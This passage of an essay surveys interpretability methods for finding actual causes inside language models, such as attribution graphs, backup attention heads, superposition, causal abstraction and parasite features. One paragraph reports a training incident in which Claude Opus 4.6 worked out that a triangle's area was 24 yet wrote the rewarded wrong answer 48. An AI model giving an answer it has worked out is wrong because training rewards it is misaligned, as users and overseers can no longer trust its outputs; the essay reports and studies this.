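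Several methods try to connect the steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which scores the influence on a whole span of output and then follows that influence back through earlier generated tokens for a limited number of steps. It gives each source token a score but does not describe the features in between. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in the reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence.

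The work involved is another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced a model with about two billion parameters and skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters. *ADAG* (2026) groups and labels features automatically, which saves human effort but adds another step that could go wrong.

For a long answer, it makes sense to resample before tracing. In the laptop example, resampling showed that the sentence about battery life made the recommendation of B likely, but not whether the model had compared the two battery figures or relied on an association with the brand. An investigator could trace a few tokens in that sentence and in the recommendation. Important paths that started at the battery figures would favour the comparison, while paths that started at the brand name would favour the association.

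### Backup heads

A network can contain a backup for one of its own components. Suppose that one attention head carries the first note's influence on the answer and another head carries the second note's. Here are two networks that both fit the original table of probabilities:

- In the backup network, the second head contributes little while the first is active and takes over if the first stops.
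- In the parallel network, both heads always contribute at full strength, but a later layer is nearly saturated, so the second contribution adds little to the first.

| Change to the run with both notes | Probability of B, backup network | Parallel network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| remove the first head | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| remove the first head and hold the second at its actual output | 0.28 | 0.85 |

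(The 0.28 assumes that the heads' contributions add on the logit scale.) Holding the second head at its actual output can distinguish the two networks, but deleting notes from the prompt or removing the first head alone can't. In the backup network the first note preempted the second, and in the parallel network the two notes overdetermined the answer. An investigator with access to the network can therefore sometimes find out which of two duplicate passages the model used.

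The best-known real case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They examined sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. The researchers also removed groups of heads to see which others became important, and found eight backup name movers.

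Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact network, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 2.57 on average. Removing the three main heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact network, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

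Their method, conditional co-ablation, finds backups by testing every other head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. The score of a head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads, $z_M$ is the logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads, instead of the eight known backups, at their actual outputs reduced the margin by 0.90.

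| Intervention | Average margin for "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" against "John" at that margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2.57 | 0.93 |
| remove the three main heads | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| also hold the eight known backups at their actual outputs | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| hold the eight highest-scoring heads instead | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Simple removal understated the main heads' contribution by a factor of three or four. Even the larger effect wouldn't usually change the answer, because "Mary" is still well ahead. The figures are therefore evidence that the main heads raised the probability of "Mary", but not that the model would have written "John" without them.

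The method scores a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other candidate head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. This result depends on removing the right heads, because removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave only 40%.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed with a separate measure of takeover in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the high-scoring heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random ones. The investigator also has to supply the main heads, so they can't start with only an unexplained answer.

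Not all eight heads are clear cases of preemption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four that behave most like name movers, and three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Other backups did take over when the main heads were removed. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the correct answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from other prompts, and Gong and colleagues used different interventions and measures, so the results aren't directly comparable. In both studies, though, some heads became much more important once the main heads were gone.

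Something similar seems to happen in larger models. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name from earlier in the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its attention heads. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate. So if suppressing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the graph may be wrong or another component may have compensated. Repeating the test with the other components held at their original states helps distinguish these possibilities.

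### An average is not a route

Most studies of circuits average their measurements over many prompts. *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page from a project on testing claims about circuits, gives the example of an attention head with an average effect of 0.5 over 100 prompts. The head may contribute moderately every time, or it may be decisive on half the prompts and irrelevant on the rest, in which case the average doesn't describe any individual run.

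In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small harmed its performance on the name task less, on average, than removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. When the circuit is missing, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name. Removing all the heads did less harm on 860 of 1,000 prompts, so the average ranks the two removals incorrectly for the other 140.

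Researchers can test a single prompt because the network's computation involves no chance, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. The *A11* page proposes applying the Halpern-Pearl conditions to the heads on each input. For each candidate head, this means searching for a set of other heads that, when held fixed, reveals the output's dependence on the candidate. With 144 heads, there are about $10^{43}$ possible sets per candidate. The page suggests a shortcut that removes everything else and restores heads gradually, but the program for it is still a placeholder.

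### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability research relies on but-for tests without allowing for their known faults. One fault is that these tests miss duplicate and backup components. Backups are easier to find than duplicates, because a researcher can remove the components already discovered and see which others become important. When components are true duplicates, removing only one has little effect, so the search has no obvious starting point.

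The other fault concerns chains, where dependence at each link doesn't guarantee dependence from one end to the other. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller thinks dependence usually won't carry through a whole chain in a neural network, where many paths connect any two components, unless everything passes through a single bottleneck.

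A feature can rank as highly influential in an attribution graph even when its effects on the output cancel out. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the output, ignoring whether each connection is positive or negative. Suppose a feature raises the logit of B by 2 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another. The feature has no net effect on the logit, but both paths add to its influence score. Someone who followed only the first path would mistake the feature for a cause of the answer.

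Dropping every such component would also be a mistake, because it would leave the boulder out of the explanation for the ducking. An earlier study had found a feature for continuing numbered lists in a small model called Pythia-70M, but the circuit didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller traced the feature's own activation instead of the final output, and found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. He recommends treating each link as a claim only about the two things it connects, and testing the whole chain separately.

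To find missed causes, Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, using more varied prompts, and activating components as well as removing them. In the two-note example, activation would identify each note's component, because either one alone raises the probability of B to 0.85.

One reply is that effects in networks come in degrees, so a duplicate would still have some measurable effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually discard effects below a set threshold, so they still end up treating each effect as either present or absent. Another reply is that missing a few causes is acceptable when the search is so large. Mueller objects that some kinds of behaviour may have more duplicates than others, so the omissions would be biased. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous duplicates in a large language model, and that components with similar roles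 usually each add something measurable.

Mueller, Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since argued for treating interactions as information rather than as errors to remove. A large interaction indicates that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the network, but it doesn't identify the relationship between them. In their tests, heads with the same sign of interaction had different relationships with the same group of other heads, and only measurements on pairs or groups could distinguish these relationships.

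### Tracing in practice

Anthropic has released a library for computing attribution graphs on openly available models. Even so, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) lists only four applications of cross-layer transcoders apart from Anthropic's foundational work.

Anthropic has used a graph to investigate one strange answer by Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, complained about doing so, and finally answered 48, which training had mistakenly rewarded for this problem. Anthropic traced the answer in the graph to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model processed the problem statement, before it began reasoning. This supports the view that the model had memorized the wrong answer, and it explains how 48 could remain likely after the model had worked out the right one.

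The account of the incident includes no test of whether the model would answer 24 with the feature suppressed. Without that test, nobody knows how much the feature raised the probability of 48, or whether other components would have produced 48 without it.

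## Which internal states can count as causes

The "say 48" feature that Anthropic found was a unit in a trained substitute for part of the network. Another substitute might have divided the same activations differently and had no "say 48" feature. The definitions of an actual cause don't determine which division is right, because each applies to a list of variables that someone has already chosen.

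A network's weights and activations are a complete list of its possible internal causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. But people want explanations in terms of concepts, such as "a note recommends B", and no single number in the network obviously corresponds to such a concept.

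### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward operation, and its activation is a single number. Each neuron in such a distributed representation contributes to the patterns for many concepts, so a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

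Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: that the prompt is in French, that it includes computer code, and that it contains a note recommending B. Each concept has a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the state by the concept's direction entry by entry, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

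| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Note reading | French reading | Code reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| note | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| code | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| note and French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one concept is active, weaker with two, and useless with three. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret. Neuron 2 has the same activation for a note as for French, so it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

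A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the concepts. It learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$, each of length one, and describes every state $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \text{minimize} \;\; \Big\lVert h - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The penalty $\lambda$ favours descriptions with few active features. In the example, the dictionary can describe the note state with one feature of strength 1. Describing it along the neurons' own axes would take two features with a total strength of 1.37, so training favours the three concept directions.

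The candidate causes depend on the size of the dictionary. If French prompts with notes are common, a dictionary with a fourth direction could describe them with a single "French note" feature of strength 1 instead of two features whose strengths total 2. The larger dictionary would then contain a candidate cause that the smaller one lacks.

### One run, three different causes

Suppose the model answers B whenever the note reading is above 0.4, and A otherwise. In this run only the note concept is active, so the state is (0.87, 0.50) and the model answers B. We can write the same state using any pair of axes at right angles. The next table shows the new note reading when each component is set to zero, one at a time.

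| Axes | Components in this run | Reading without the first | Reading without the second | Minimal cause of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the two neurons | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | neuron 1 |
| the note direction and one at right angles to it | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | the note direction |
| two axes at 45 degrees to the note direction | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | both components together |

The network, prompt and answer are the same in every row. With the last pair of axes, the case has the same structure as the forest fire example with the match and the lightning, but the duplication comes entirely from the choice of axes. A claim that a cause is minimal therefore means little unless the investigator specifies the set of variables being considered.

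### Matching a simple model to the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a concept-level variable belongs in an explanation of a network. An investigator writes down a simple causal model and checks that interventions on it match interventions on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

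Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simple model and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates this intervention into one on the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into values of the simple model's variables. The equation must hold for every intervention under consideration.

For the two-note example with greedy decoding, the simple model could have one variable, $R$, for whether any note recommends B. We can test this model by running the network without notes but replacing the state assigned to $R$ with its state from a run with notes. The simple model predicts that the answer will then be B. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the simple model's prediction. If it is high, $R$ becomes a candidate variable for the definitions of an actual cause, alongside the notes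 and the answer.

Researchers usually have to rotate the axes to find a match. In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs have the same relation ("same" or "different"). A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work couldn't match these intermediate results to sets of neurons in a trained network, but that a rotation made a match possible.

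Matching behaviour also doesn't show where in the network a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating a variable requires an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable its own block of low-level variables.

### When any algorithm fits any network

If rotations are acceptable, more flexible translations might be too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

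- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer's state still identifies the input exactly.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The middle assumptions explain why this is possible. If a state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the algorithm's answer and then put the network into a state that produces that answer. The investigator then attributes to the network a computation that the translation performed.

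Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Flexible translations reached near-perfect accuracy on models with random weights, and could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

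One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The learned translation failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, and an investigator learns little about the network from a translation that works only on the examples used to train it. For one algorithm in the same-or-different task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every translation the researchers tried, perhaps because their translations were not flexible enough.

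Another reply is to allow only linear translations. This is reasonable if networks represent concepts linearly, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions, while Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a causal variable had a non-linear representation.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think that even a contrived translation gives real control over the network, but that it lacks explanatory value because it won't predict behaviour on new inputs. However, they add that it is hard to imagine what more someone could demand if they wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

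When explaining a single completion, it seems too generous to allow a flexible translation between the network's internal states and the variables in the explanation. Such a translation could make a "note" variable control the answer even in a random network that has never learned to use notes, so finding that variable is poor evidence that it did anything in the original run. An investigator can guard against this by training the translation on other prompts and testing it on the completion being investigated, and by repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real network is weak evidence that the variable mattered.

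### Parasite features

Even linear translations can create false causes. Suppose a state has two components. The first is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the answer, which is B if this component is positive and A otherwise. The second component is −0.2 for one French prompt and one English prompt, so both get the answer A.

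If we copy the French run's component along the diagonal between the two axes into the English run, the English state changes from (−1, −0.2) to (0, 0.8), and the answer changes to B. This swap makes the prompt's language look like a cause of the answer, although neither prompt produced B and the network does not use the language to compute its answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a parasite feature as a variable that combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper proves that a linear translation can always create one if the inputs form tight, well-separated groups and a suitable output direction exists. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

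They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, they found a variable through which a subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are", although no competent model of English follows that rule.

Their other case is more worrying because the variable was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might store whether the units digits produce a carry. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a variable that behaved like this. Copying in "no carry" from another sum was supposed to change 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. But removing the two dimensions that contained the variable only reduced the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The variable could control the answer,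 but the model hardly needed it. (Other components may have compensated for the removal, as backup heads do, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

They also mapped which states led to which outputs. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could line up. An investigator can make the same map before calling a feature a cause.

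### More than one correct circuit

Méloux and colleagues, cited by Sutter and colleagues, show that many different algorithms can match the same network. Two teams could therefore publish different circuits for one answer, and both could pass their tests.

Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that show how this affects which internal states count as causes. Each circuit takes two pairs of binary inputs and outputs 1 if the two inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither.

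- In the comparing circuit, $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ whether the second does. The output is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.
- In the direct circuit, $D_1$ also records whether the first pair matches, but $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$.

One can translate the direct circuit into the comparing circuit without losing information, because $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair matches. Yet $B_1$ is a but-for cause of the output, while $D_1$, which always has the same value, has no effect on it. Changing $B_1$ corresponds to a complicated intervention on the direct circuit that fixes $D_1$ and rewires $D_2$.

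Many people would say that the direct circuit doesn't really compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that the direct circuit does implement the comparison in a minimal sense. But for a claim about one run, the difference between the circuits affects more than how good the explanation is. If a hardware fault had flipped the stored value of $D_1$, the output would have been the same. This is a reason to prefer variables that the network stores and uses.

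Learned dictionaries have the same problem, because different methods extract different features from the same activations. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that finds small groups of neurons that are active together. Its features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than features from sparse autoencoders did. Being able to steer the output with a dictionary's features therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct dictionary.

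### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of this freedom because they are part of the network. Researchers had mostly given up on using them to explain models, but several results from 2026 suggest that they are easier to interpret than most had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and introduced a circuit-tracing method based on neurons.

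Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), where he argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, and that researchers don't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

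Cammarata says that when neurons still appear to have mixed meanings, it is mostly because they gradually extend to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts layers on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

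That model may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token grew about twentyfold. A list of the neurons that mattered for one token would therefore be much longer for a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to interpret.

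A neuron always adds the same vector to the network's state, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The most relevant finding for explaining one run is that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

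One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In a single run about the Gospel, the neuron has one clear role, so an account of that run doesn't need to mention passwords.

If these findings hold up, an investigator could trace feed-forward layers without a substitute network or its error nodes, and would have less freedom to choose variables that favour a particular explanation. Attention and the vectors that pass between layers would still need separate treatment. Using neurons would not remove the problem of duplicates either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A minimal cause could then be a set of dozens of neurons, which an investigator would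 want to describe by what they have in common.

### How finely to describe a cause

Philosophers have a rule, called proportionality, for choosing the level of description for a cause. Roughly, a cause should include what made a difference to the effect and leave out what didn't. Stephen Yablo, who proposed the rule in 1992, used the example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "The triangle was red" is a better account of the cause than "the triangle was scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "The triangle was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at blue.

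The rule resolves the conflict between the three pairs of axes. The exact state (0.87, 0.50) is too specific, like scarlet, because many other states would also have led to B. The proportional cause is that the note reading was above 0.4, which is the same fact whichever axes are used.

It also gives a sensible result for the two notes. One note raises the probability of B almost as much as two do, so "at least one note recommended B" explains the answer better than a claim about either note by itself. How specific the cause should be depends on how precisely the question describes the effect, so an explanation of why the probability was 0.90 rather than 0.85 would have to mention both notes.

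However, the rule makes explanations empty if taken to an extreme. The most proportional internal cause of B is that the network was in one of the states that lead to B. This leaves out every irrelevant detail, but the asker learns nothing from it. A useful variable must also have a description that doesn't refer to the network's own answer, such as "a note recommends B", and should predict what the network does on new prompts.

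A variable that fits the network less exactly may even be more useful for prediction. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. A more complicated algorithm could include the exception, but the simple one may be more useful and lets us call the exception a mistake. But if the run we are explaining involved that input, the exception is what we need to explain.

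Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now does more research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction, partly because investigations of misaligned behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Unusual states

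Intervening inside a network can create states that no prompt would produce. In the superposition example, setting neuron 1 to zero changes the state from (0.87, 0.50) to (0, 0.50). The note reading falls to 0.25, but the French reading rises from 0 to 0.25, so the network responds as though the prompt were slightly French.

We can still learn about the network from such a test, because the network has a definite response to any state. It is less clear whether the test applies to the actual run. The 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition allows strange suppositions, such as an accurate throw that doesn't hit the bottle, but the supporting facts must keep their actual values. Here, an investigator who meant to remove only the note also changes the French reading. Setting the component along the note direction to zero would avoid this, since every reading would then be zero.

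Researchers disagree about how much it matters if an intervention puts a model in an unusual state. As Sutter and colleagues describe the debate, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some interventions produce illusions by activating a dormant direction, one that affects the output but doesn't vary in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention that uses directions that don't affect the output isn't necessarily misleading. Grant and colleagues later divided departures from ordinary states into harmless ones and harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways.

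As a precaution, researchers can copy the replacement state from a realistic alternative, such as the same prompt without the notes, which also makes the comparison behind the causal claim explicit. But mixing parts of two runs may still create a state that neither prompt could produce. Checking whether the final state looks ordinary isn't enough either, because a parasite feature can move the network into a state that it normally reaches from other inputs. A removal test is also useful, since the carry variable passed the swapping test even though the model hardly needed it.

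An investigator can also change a component gradually. In the example, the answer switches from B to A when the investigator lowers the strength of the note direction from 1 to 0.4. If values around 0.4 are common in other runs, the test stays within the network's normal range. If the answer switches only at values far outside that range, the test shows that the component can change the answer, but not that its normal variation ever does so.
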